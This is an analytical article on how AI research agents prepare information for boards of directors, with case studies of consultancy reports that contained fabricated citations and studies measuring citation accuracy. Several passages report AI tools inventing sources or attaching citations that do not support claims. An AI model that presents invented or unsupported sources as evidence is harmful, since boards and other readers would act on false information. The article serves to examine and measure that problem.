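# AI research agents and the reliability of the information boards of directors rely on

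## What is an AI research agent, and what makes board information reliable?

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that plans a search, reads sources and writes a cited report with little human help. Vendors often call it "deep research", the name of a product OpenAI launched in February 2025. In one worked example from the announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent researches which countries a company should target with a new translation app, which is close to a question a board might ask. At launch, the agent took 5 to 30 minutes on such a request, and OpenAI compared the result to a research analyst's work.

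Boards of directors, and boards of trustees in charities, regularly make decisions based mostly on papers that other people wrote. Consultants, executives and directors now use AI research agents to prepare some of what the board reads. It is hard to judge whether this leaves a board better informed without first distinguishing the senses of "reliable", because a report can be sound in one respect and useless in another.

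### How a board gets its information

Most directors of a large company are non-executives, meaning they sit on the board without holding a management job. They typically meet a few times a year, often serve on several boards and see little of daily operations, as the business-school academics Shekshnia and Yakubovich wrote in Board Agenda in 2025. They therefore depend on the information they are given, and nearly all of it comes from the management team that the board has to oversee, as DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz point out in *Using AI in the Boardroom*, a memorandum from the accounting firm PwC.

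Directors receive the information in the board pack, the set of papers sent to them before a meeting. An executive sponsors each paper, and an author (often someone who has never sat in a boardroom) decides what to include and how to summarise it. The company secretary, the officer who supports the board and organises its meetings, collects the papers. Directors then read them and question management.

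In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes the governance code for listed companies. Its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), which is advice and not law, makes the chief executive responsible for ensuring that management supplies accurate, timely and clear information. Under the guidance, the company secretary is responsible for keeping information flowing, and non-executives should go back to management when a paper is inadequate or unclear.

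In practice, board papers seem to get less checking. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026) quotes a governance professional who says their team requests the papers and puts them in the pack without reviewing them. Checking the content is the executive sponsor's job, but the sponsor generally has no time for it. The average pack ran to 220 pages in 2025, which would take seven to 20 hours to read. Directors spend about four, though that figure is anecdotal. The guidance may also overstate the problem, because the Chartered Governance Institute produced it with Board Intelligence, a company that sells board reporting software. But Justice Michael Lee described much the same behaviour in a 2026 Australian case against former directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment. He complained of packs that had swollen into "an electronic publishing project", and thought that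 authors put everything in partly to protect themselves from later criticism. According to *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), directors respond by reading what looks central, scanning the rest and assuming that someone would have highlighted anything truly alarming.

### What the agent does, step by step

Products differ in the details but follow a similar sequence, starting with the user's question. In ChatGPT, the user describes what they want, the system may ask clarifying questions, and it then proposes a research plan that the user can edit before the research starts, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The user can also upload files, connect company document stores, or restrict the search to particular websites. This step probably gets less attention than it deserves. "Should we enter Poland?" could mean "How big is the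 Polish market?" or "Could we make money there?", and the plan determines which question the agent researches.

Next the agent breaks the question into smaller ones and plans searches for each. In a system with several agents, an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that when the orchestrator gave short, vague assignments such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subordinate agent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the orchestrator give each agent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits on its task.

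The agent then searches and reads in a loop. After each result it chooses its next step, which might be to narrow the query or abandon a dead end. The instructions printed in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, allow the agent one action per turn, either a search or a page visit, and let it visit only addresses that an earlier search returned. Under such a rule, a page that no search returns cannot enter the report, however important it is.

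The agent takes notes as it works because a language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's orchestrator saves its plan to a separate memory, since the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The agents under it return condensed findings rather than whole pages. Findings can be condensed in several stages. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), "reader" agents extract snippets from documents, an "aggregator" merges the snippets into miniature reports, and a "writer" produces the final text. An agent in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) can summarise its own earlier turns and then work from the summary.

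*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) puts the whole process in formal terms, and the notation is useful for seeing where information can get lost. Before step $t$ the agent holds a research state $s_{t-1}$, made up of the current plan, the evidence so far and its own working notes. It picks an action $a_t$ (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), which produces an output $o_t$, and then it updates the state:

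$$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$$

After the last step $T$, the agent generates the report from the final state, $r = G(s_T)$. That state mixes outside evidence, gathered by searching and reading, with text the agent produced itself by planning, analysing and synthesising. The input to $G$ is this state, not the original web pages. If a qualification such as "in cities only" drops out of the notes halfway through, the agent cannot recover it without reopening the page.

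Last, the agent writes the report and attaches citations, though designs differ in when they link claims to sources. The reader-and-writer system above keeps each snippet's source attached from the moment it extracts the snippet. Anthropic's system writes the report first, and then a separate citation agent checks the text and the documents to find where citations belong. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) presents a similar layout, with a review agent at the end, as the general pattern for such systems. Anthropic describes its final step as making sure that every claim has a proper source, but this is the step's purpose, not a measure of how well it works.

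Some designers add a check before the agent starts writing. The instructions in *DAGent* (2026) require the agent to stop, review its evidence and go back to searching if anything on its checklist is weak or unconfirmed. They also tell a blocked agent to assume that a discoverable answer exists, which is sensible for preventing it from giving up early but less sensible when nobody has published the figures. The *Dr.Credit* instructions forbid citing failed visits or invented identifiers, presumably because agents had done so.

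### How agents differ from chatbots and summarisers

A chatbot answering from memory generates text from patterns it learned in training. If the user asks for references, it generates those the same way, without checking that they exist. An agent at least works from real pages that it has opened.

The line between research agents and simpler search tools is not sharp. OpenAI distinguishes deep research from ordinary search, which pulls recent web information and returns a short summary with links. A related technique, retrieval-augmented generation, fetches the passages most similar to the user's question and writes an answer from them without searching again. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) says that deep research typically requires at least 20 pieces of information from ten or more queries, along with some non-trivial reasoning. Its output consists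 of claims, which may rest on sub-claims. The thresholds look somewhat arbitrary, but the idea of claims resting on other claims will be useful below.

A summariser condenses papers that someone has supplied, such as the board pack, and does not look elsewhere. Even a perfect summary can therefore pass on every omission in the originals. A summariser may flag that a paper has no section on risks, but it cannot supply the missing risks. One board chair raised a version of this worry with Shekshnia and Yakubovich, asking how AI could make a board more independent of management if it learned only from management's data.

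The same product often does all of these jobs, so a director who hears that a colleague "ran it past ChatGPT" learns very little about how the colleague used it.

### Five tests of reliability

A claim here means one statement in a report that a reader could check as true or false, such as "Poland has 38 million people." The recommendation "we should enter Poland" rests on claims but is not itself a claim. Five tests determine reliability.

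1. The claim is true.
2. The source exists. A citation to a source that does not exist is a fabricated reference. Link validity, meaning whether a cited web address opens, is only a rough guide to this, since genuine pages move and a working link can lead to the wrong page.
3. The source supports the claim. The term for this is citation support.
4. Nothing material is missing, where "material" means that it could change the decision. Unwelcome news belongs here.
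5. A reader can check it. Verifiability is a matter of how easily someone can trace a claim to its evidence and test it.

Existing standards for board papers cover the first and fourth tests fairly well. The FRC wants papers to be accurate and comprehensive, and the checklist in Pantelides covers missing essentials and candour about bad news, but neither has an item on sources. People who build agents tend to focus more on sources. Anthropic graded its system on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness and source quality, as well as efficient use of tools. But it defined factual accuracy as whether claims match their sources, so a claim could count as accurate and still be wrong because its source was wrong.

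An invented example shows how a claim can pass one test and fail another. The board of a British company that makes diagnostic kits for vets has to decide whether to start selling in Poland. An agent produces a tidy report containing these four claims.

| Claim | What a checker finds | True? | Source exists? | Source supports it? | Reader can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish vets spend €40 million a year on kits | The figure on the cited page covers all of central Europe | No | Yes | No | Yes |
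| The Polish market is growing 9% a year | The cited article does give 9%, but official statistics show 2% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sales licence takes about six months | Correct, but the cited ministry guide does not exist | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two rivals hold most of the market | Correct, but the evidence sits in a database that the company cannot open | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The fourth test has no column because it applies to the report as a whole. For example, the report might omit that the largest Polish wholesaler has signed an exclusive contract until 2030 with one of the two rivals. Even if the board corrected every row of the table, it could still enter a market where it has no way of reaching customers.

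The errors also differ in how far they spread. Suppose the report goes on to forecast €6 million in annual sales, a 15% share of the €40 million. If Poland accounts for only €8 million of the regional total, the same share yields €1.2 million. The €6 million forecast has no citation and its arithmetic is correct, but it is wrong because it was calculated from the €40 million figure. The licence claim has the most embarrassing citation of the four but does not affect the decision.

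The checks also differ in how much time and expertise they require, and the quick ones would not have saved this board. A company secretary can see in seconds whether a link opens, and can establish in a few minutes whether the page supports the sentence. Finding out whether the sentence is true may require other sources, and finding the missing contract probably requires someone who knows the Polish veterinary trade.

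### Reliable compared with what?

None of this yet shows whether the agent has made the board's information worse, because that depends on what the board would have had without it. That might have been a consultant's study, last year's paper with the dates changed, or a paper from the sales director, who has wanted to go into Poland for years.

The ordinary chain also fails without AI, and the following two cases both fail the fourth test. At Star Entertainment, some of the relevant facts did reach the board packs, but sometimes only in appendices or in understated form in the chief executive's reports, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*. Board Agenda describes an unnamed firm whose board approved a health and safety plan based on employee surveys that left out contractors. Incidents fell among the firm's own staff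 and rose at the contractors' sites.

A fair comparison has to apply the same tests to board papers written by agents and by management. A management paper with no citations cannot contain a fabricated reference, so a count of fabricated references would always favour it, even though a director has less chance of tracing its claims to evidence. On the other hand, the director can question the person who wrote it at the meeting, while somebody else has to answer for an agent's work.

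It also matters whether the agent's report replaces the usual paper or accompanies it. The PwC memorandum by DeNicola and colleagues describes the second arrangement, with AI as an independent baseline against which directors can compare what management presents. The FRC similarly suggests an independent report or a devil's advocate for significant decisions. In the Polish example, the agent might find the wholesaler's contract but get the growth rate wrong. Its report could well improve the decision if the board also has the sales director's paper, but if the report replaces that paper, the wrong growth rate is the only one the board sees.

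## How does AI-written research reach a board, and what has gone wrong?

AI-written research can reach a board in four ways. An outside adviser can use it in a report, management can use it in board papers, the software that delivers the board pack can generate it, and a director can produce it privately. The board usually knows about the software, because the company has to buy it. In the other three cases, the board depends on somebody choosing to mention the research.

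### The four routes

Outside advisers now use AI routinely. The Management Consultancies Association, a British trade body whose members include Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, surveyed its members at the start of 2026. According to Raconteur, 76% of firms reported using AI for research and information gathering, and about two-thirds used it to generate text. An independent consultant told Raconteur that practice varies by team, partner and type of engagement, so a firm's published AI policy is weak evidence of how it produced a particular report. The board will probably learn how a report was produced only if the contract requires disclosure or the adviser volunteers the information.

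AI use is harder to detect in management's drafts. In a survey by OnBoard (2026), a company that sells board software, half of the respondents said AI had made preparing board materials more efficient. The finished paper reaches directors under an executive's name and looks like any other paper. The executive may not know AI was used either, if an analyst two levels down ran the search and pasted in the result. The board is unlikely to find out unless the company requires authors to declare their use of AI.

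Board software is the most visible route, but for now it seems to bring in little outside research. OnBoard's assistant answers from the board's own minutes and documents, so it is closer to a summariser than a research agent. That may change. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), the head of Diligent, another seller of board software, says that clients want "a Middle East expert, a sustainability expert, a futurist", and he expects AI specialists to reduce boards' reliance on external advisers. Such specialists would have to draw on sources outside the company. Directors would still know that the tool existed, but not always which of their colleagues' points came from it.

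A director's private use of AI is the hardest to detect. A director who asks ChatGPT about a competitor the night before a meeting may repeat the answer as if it were general knowledge, and the company secretary has no paper to check. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports a survey that Diligent ran with *Corporate Board Member*, in which 49% of directors had heard of board members using consumer AI tools for board work. Yet 96% knew of no case in which anyone had put board papers into an unapproved tool. Perhaps directors use consumer tools only for general questions, or they upload papers and don't tell each other.

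### Why the surveys disagree

Three surveys published in mid-2026 give very different pictures of how common AI use is among directors.

OnBoard surveyed 531 "governance professionals", including directors, chief executives, company secretaries and board administrators, and closed the survey on 1 June. Among the directors, 92% had used AI for board work in the previous six months. OnBoard presents this as a rise from 69% in 2025, which probably overstates the increase, because the 69% appears to cover all respondents and the equivalent figure for 2026 is 89%. Of all respondents, 63% sat on or worked for boards without a formal AI policy, including 25% whose boards were still drafting one.

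The Diligent and Corporate Board Member survey covered 104 directors of US public companies. Of these, 82% had used generative AI in their board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Fifty-four percent said their company had no guidance on directors' use of AI, and 6% reported a formal policy specific to the board.

*How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports on a Deloitte survey answered by 92 public and 14 private companies, rather than by individual directors. Most respondents were unsure whether their directors used AI for board work, and nearly half of the public companies did not expressly support such use.

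The surveys disagree mostly because different people answered them. Directors know whether they used ChatGPT last month, but their companies often don't. Deloitte's result is therefore compatible with the other two, and together the three suggest that many companies don't know whether their directors use AI. The gap between 82% and 92% is harder to interpret. OnBoard's sample includes charities and other nonprofits, whose directors most often used AI for minutes, and a director who used it once to tidy up the minutes counts as a user. With only 104 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

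OnBoard and Diligent both sell board software, so they benefit from a finding that directors use AI heavily and without supervision. OnBoard ends its report with a pitch for its own AI product. It also claims a probability of over 90% that several members of any given board have run the board pack through a consumer AI tool in the last ninety days. The published figures do not establish this, because they cover six months and do not separate consumer tools from versions licensed by the company. Of the directors who used AI, 54% had summarised board papers with it, but some presumably used licensed versions. In the Diligent survey, only about 30% of directors had summarised board papers with AI. Deloitte also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice to companies on subjects like this one.

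None of the surveys measured the use of research agents specifically. The closest figures are from OnBoard's survey, where 40% of AI-using directors used AI to research topics or analyse data, and Diligent's, where 45% of directors used it to prepare for discussions or benchmark peers, competitors or market trends. Much of that could have been ordinary chatbot use. The 92% is at best a loose upper limit on the share of directors who bring an agent's findings to a meeting, and it excludes findings that reach the board through advisers and management.

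OnBoard also asked how AI had harmed the board's effectiveness. The most common answer was data privacy and confidentiality, at 38%. Only 14% named inconsistent or unreliable outputs, which could mean either that such errors are rare or that few people notice them.

### Lloyds and Samruk-Kazyna

Some boards have adopted AI openly. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support boardroom work, according to a report in The Times that Birchall cites. Executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, do analysis before high-level meetings and counter human bias. The analysis matters most here because an error in it could shape the discussion. But since directors at Lloyds know about the agent, they can ask what it contributed.

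In 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board and gave it voting rights. The fund's chief executive says that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator objects that the appointment breaches national law, though SKAI remains on the board as a pilot, according to a filing that Birchall cites. Normally an agent's mistake can affect a decision only if a director accepts it, but a system with a vote can affect the decision directly. Nobody is accountable for that vote, because the law cannot hold a bot personally responsible, as an executive at the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall.

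SKAI may not be the only case. The head of the board practice at the search firm Odgers knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but he calls this "very uncommon".

### Deloitte in Australia and Canada

The best-documented failures came through outside advisers. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system that automates welfare penalties. Deloitte's 237-page report, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. According to Infobae, a University of Sydney academic noticed a problem when he saw a colleague credited with a book he knew did not exist.

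In October Deloitte produced a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that gives companies access to OpenAI's models, and wrote that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. The department agreed. But a critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed. The critic's argument seems stronger. The findings may never have depended on the invented sources, but then it is unclear why Deloitte cited them as evidence. In a letter of apology to the department, which does not mention AI, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

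Accounts of Deloitte's refund often confuse it with the value of the contract, which was about A$440,000. Deloitte refunded only the last instalment. A department spokesperson quoted by CFO Dive put this at just over A$97,000. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that the Finance Department gave the exact figure at a Senate hearing as A$97,587, or about 22% of the contract. Raconteur, however, describes Deloitte as having paid "a partial refund of A$440,000". An agent that read only that article could cite it accurately and still give the board a figure more than four times the actual refund.

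The Canadian case involved more money. In May 2025 the government of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page health staffing plan by Deloitte that had cost nearly C$1.6 million. That November the Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited academic papers that do not exist, at least four of them by Raconteur's count. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that some of the false citations supported cost-effectiveness analyses. Others named real researchers as authors. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, alongside six other people, only three of whom she had ever worked with.

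Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations. It said that AI had not written the report and that staff had used AI selectively "to support a small number of research citations". This may mean that someone wrote the claims first and then asked a tool to find sources for them. If so, the claims were never based on the citations, and correcting the citations would not show whether the claims were true.

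Of the consultancy cases, these two most resemble what a board buys from an adviser. In both, a client paid for work it intended to act on, and people outside the client and the firm found the errors after publication.

### EY, KPMG and PwC

The evidence on the other three firms comes mainly from GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations begun in May 2026. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and invented citations, so it has a commercial reason to find both. It chose these reports by scanning consultancies' publications for suspicious citations, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often consultancies make such errors. Its citation checker flags anything it cannot verify online. GPTZero admits that this produces false alarms, but a member of staff then checks the results by hand.

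The firms' role is also less clear than in the Deloitte cases. Infobae notes that only Deloitte has acknowledged using AI. The EY, KPMG and PwC reports were marketing papers that nobody had commissioned, so a board would most likely encounter them second-hand, as a footnote in a management paper or a source found by an AI agent.

EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes such as air miles, in late 2025. GPTZero found that 16 of its 27 citations pointed to nonexistent sources and that another four might not exist online, according to Raconteur. Nearly all the web addresses were broken or invented. *Points of Attack* also contained a contradiction that a careful reader could have caught without opening any of the sources. In the executive summary, $200 billion was the value of all the world's loyalty points, of which 30% to 50% went unused. On page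 10, it was the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. EY removed the report and said that it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that the study had no connection to client work, according to The Indian Express.

KPMG's *Total Experience*, published in October 2025, described how companies in different countries use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero judged that only five of its 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 probably referred to real sources but reworded the title or named the wrong author, and 12 were too vague to trace. So Infobae is wrong to say that only five led to real sources. GPTZero classed 16 of the 45 as hallucinations, under a stricter definition than it applies to academic papers.

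GPTZero also looked at whether the likely source supported the claim. Its verdicts on the individual citations add up as follows.

| Citation | Number | Source supports the claim | Partly | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled but traceable | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Too vague to trace | 12 | not assessed | not assessed | not assessed |

An accurate citation evidently did not guarantee that the source supported the claim, though the numbers are small and the judgments are GPTZero's own. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported what KPMG had written, and one of the other four looks like a misplaced footnote. But 11 of the garbled citations led to a page that fully supported KPMG's claim.

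The unsupported claims tended to describe more AI than their sources did. KPMG claimed that a Japanese railway uses AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruption, but the 2019 press release it cited does not mention AI. For the Dutch telecoms company KPN, it cited a story in which the "agents" are human. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agents at work in each country, and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. This is a guess, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system used and the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed.

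The Financial Times verified the errors GPTZero reported, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The Indian Express reports that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London called KPMG's claims about them untrue or misleading. KPMG then withdrew the report. It said it expects staff to check content and verify sources when they use AI, but did not say whether anyone had done so.

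GPTZero examined four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. PwC intended the reports to help partners win consulting work, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*. Only four citations in them met GPTZero's definition of a fabrication. The more serious problem was that the reports cited real sources that did not support the text.

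In *Transforming Governance* (2025), PwC promoted a framework called Citizen Pulse, which analyses data on how citizens experience public services, and claimed that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. None of the cited pages mentions it, and the footnote for Australia links to the home page of the government's services portal. GPTZero concludes that PwC appears to have hallucinated both the product and its supposed users. That may go too far, because PwC Australia ran surveys under the Citizen Pulse name between 2018 and 2023, though they do not seem connected to the framework in the report.

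Other errors would matter more to a board weighing an investment. A PwC report on electric vehicles put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million, while the cited source gives 3.58 million. GPTZero thinks the larger number is a count of electric cars sold. Kundu reports in *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* that PwC's only source for a success story about JPMorgan was a blog post by a teenager with 280 followers. One link carried a ChatGPT tracking tag, which is good evidence that someone used the chatbot to find that source but doesn't show who wrote the text around it. PwC said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

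In a newer case, from November 2026, GPTZero rejected 15 of the 89 sources in an Accenture report on AI in Africa. *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Accenture blamed human error and denied that AI was responsible, and that GPTZero accepts its analysis does not prove AI wrote the text. The report placed Ghana 47th in a ranking of governments' readiness for AI, but Ghana had actually come 141st. A board relying on that figure would be misled whether a person or AI made the mistake. But not every bad citation is evidence that AI has made board information worse, because people also misquote sources.

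It is also unclear what kind of tool produced the errors. EY's dead links and invented titles look like a chatbot generating references from memory, while KPMG's reworded titles of real pages look more like the work of a tool that had searched for sources. Neither firm has explained how the errors arose. The firms also produced most of these reports in 2024 and 2025, with older tools than those on sale in late 2026. The cases do show that large advisory firms published work without checks that would have taken a few hours. In each of the Big Four cases, an outsider found the errors, though errors that firms caught before publication would never have become public.

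### How an invented source spreads

One of EY's false citations seems to have come from a blog post that the financial technology magazine Financial IT published about six months before EY's report. The post claimed that more than $200 billion in loyalty points sits idle each year, and it listed as a source a 2022 McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report" that does not exist. GPTZero found that EY's report listed the same source and contained a nearly identical sentence about idle points.

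Copying is the most likely explanation, although two people using similar chatbots could conceivably have received the same plausible title. If EY's authors or their tool did copy it, they were working from a real page that opened and supported the $200 billion figure. The problem was in the source that page cited, which nobody at EY seems to have looked for.

EY's report then became a source itself. The Canberra Times referred to it in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long companies take on average to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on the report's false claims. GPTZero also published screenshots in which Perplexity, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.5 Thinking repeat false claims from PwC's report on cyber security for electric vehicles. A few screenshots show that this can happen but not how often, and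 GPTZero had an incentive to pick questions that would produce such answers.

Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a well-known firm's report ranks highly in searches and looks authoritative to both people and software. Withdrawing the report does not remove the articles that have already quoted it. The usual check, reading the cited page, does not help much because the page does contain the claim. The reader also has to check the page's own source, and in EY's case would have found nothing there.

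This also weakens the case for using an agent as an independent check on management. Suppose a retailer's board is considering a loyalty scheme. Management's paper quotes the $200 billion figure from a consultant's report, and a director asks an agent to verify it. The agent finds the figure in EY's report and in a newspaper. The director now appears to have three separate confirmations, but they may all go back to the same blog post.

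## How often are the agents' statements and citations right?

In published tests, the links in AI research agents' reports usually open, but the linked page often does not support the claim. For agents built on commercial models, the share of citations that support their claims ranges from about 39% to 90%, partly because the researchers counted differently. None of the figures comes from a model released since September 2026.

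### Do the cited sources exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the web addresses that AI systems cite actually open. They used reports that Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already collected for *DeepResearch Bench*. Those reports answer 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Rao and colleagues analysed two agents, from Google and OpenAI, and eight ordinary models with a search tool.

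The study's software requested each web address and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It counted a failed address as dead if the archive had a copy, because the page must once have existed, and as fabricated if it did not. By this definition, between 3.0% and 13.3% of addresses were fabricated, depending on the system, and between 5.4% and 18.5% failed to open for either reason. The table shows a selection of the results.

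| System (2025 versions) | Addresses per task | Failed to open | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro agent | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI agent | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

The two agents fabricated 10.7% of their addresses overall, and the eight search models fabricated 4.8%. Rao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate more, but the evidence for this is thin because the two agents' results conflict. Gemini's agent fabricated nearly three times as often as the Gemini models with search, while OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of the four OpenAI search models in the test. Gemini's agent also supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the agents' overall rate mostly reflects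 its results.

The number of fabricated addresses per report also depends on how many addresses the system cites. At these rates, a report from Gemini's agent contained about 15 fabricated addresses, and one from OpenAI's agent contained one or two. GPT-4.1 with search cited so few addresses that a user would see a fabricated one in only about one of every five or six answers.

Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, which seems too confident. Many real pages are missing from the Wayback Machine, and if one of them has also gone offline, this method counts it as fabricated. A fabricated address also doesn't always mean a fabricated reference, since a system can garble the address of a real page, much as KPMG's report garbled the titles of real sources. On the other hand, the method does not check authors, titles or quotations, so an invented quotation with a working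 link would pass.

The choice of systems probably makes the range look better than it should. Rao and colleagues excluded 13 of the 23 systems for which they had data, including three whose addresses all came out as fabricated. They suspected that those three had not really searched the web. This is a reasonable ground for exclusion in a study of search, but somebody who bought one of those products would still have received the citations. (The abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses for the ten systems. The published counts for the ten add up to about 23,000, so the larger number presumably includes excluded systems.)

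In a second part of the study, Rao and colleagues put 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. All three models had search, but none was running as an agent. Overall, 8.2% of the web addresses failed. Business had the lowest failure rate of any field at 5.4%, and economics had 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for healthcare and 11.4% for theology. The addresses came from the search tools' records, not the text of the answers, so some may be pages that a model found but never cited.

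These rates are much better than those of a chatbot answering from memory. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, which Rao and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Dead links are also common in human work. By 2014, more than 70% of the addresses in the Harvard Law Review no longer led to the cited material. A dead link is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote something, though an address that never existed is much stronger.

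### Do the sources support the claims?

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested whether citations supported the statements in products' answers, using the versions available to the public on 27 August 2025. Most of the team works at Salesforce, and one member works at Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the products. The researchers asked 303 questions, of which 168 were about contested public issues, many worded with a slant, and 135 came from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

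A model judge, meaning a language model that grades another system's output, did most of the grading. It split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source the answer listed. Write $C_{ij} = 1$ if statement $i$ cites source $j$, and $F_{ij} = 1$ if source $j$ supports statement $i$. Citation accuracy is then the share of citations for which both are true:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

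Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that point to a source supporting the statement, so an answer with four such citations out of seven scores 57%. Among the agents, OpenAI's (running on GPT-5) scored 79.1%, You.com's 72.3%, Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper 62.1%, Perplexity's 58.0%, Gemini's 50.3%, and a second You.com agent, ARI, 39.3%. The ordinary search tools scored between 31.4% and 68.3%.

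Sometimes an agent cites the wrong source for a statement even though another source in its list supports it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues therefore also counted the relevant statements that no listed source supports. These made up 12.5% of relevant statements for OpenAI's agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Unsupported statements are a worse problem for a board than misplaced citations, because a reader who checks every listed source still finds no evidence for them.

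Some of these numbers look wrong, though. The results table gives Gemini's agent 50.3% for citation accuracy, while the text gives 40.3%. Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported statements is also hard to reconcile with its 58.0% citation accuracy, because a statement with an accurate citation is by definition supported. Both can be right only if nearly all of Perplexity's accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The broad finding that citation accuracy was often well below 80% doesn't depend on any one of these figures, but a comparison between two products might.

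Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested newer models. They work for PwC in the United States, which sells advice and so may have an interest in showing that AI research needs expert checking. They built one agent and ran 14 models in it, rather than using the vendors' own agents. They took their questions from two existing sets, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. The answers to BrowseComp's questions are hard to find on the web.

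Their software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to citations and fetched the cited pages. It then checked whether each link opened, and model judges decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows six of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
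|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 agents, at least 94% of the links worked, but the share of citations that supported the agents' claims ranged from 38.9% to 76.8%. Three open models, which anyone can download, did worse. They produced a cited report for at most 40% of the questions, and 24.4% of the weakest model's citations supported its claims. Citations were also less likely to support the claims when an agent searched more.

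More than half of GPT-5.4's claims would not match the pages cited for them, but a quick check of the links would not show this. A company secretary who clicked on ten links would probably see ten working pages, nearly all about the right subject, and could reasonably conclude that the report was well sourced. GPTZero found a similar pattern when it checked KPMG's report by hand.

The last measure in Onweller and colleagues' study, which they call "factual accuracy", tests whether the cited page supports a claim. A claim fails if the page contradicts it or does not mention it, or if the judge is unsure. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% therefore does not mean that more than half of what it wrote was false. As in the Polish example, the test can fail a true claim or pass a false one.

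The test may also be harsh. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the source may not have been meant to cover. For the check on topic, the judge was given only 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether the same limit applied to the check on facts. If it did, a claim based on a figure on page 30 of an annual report would count as unsupported.

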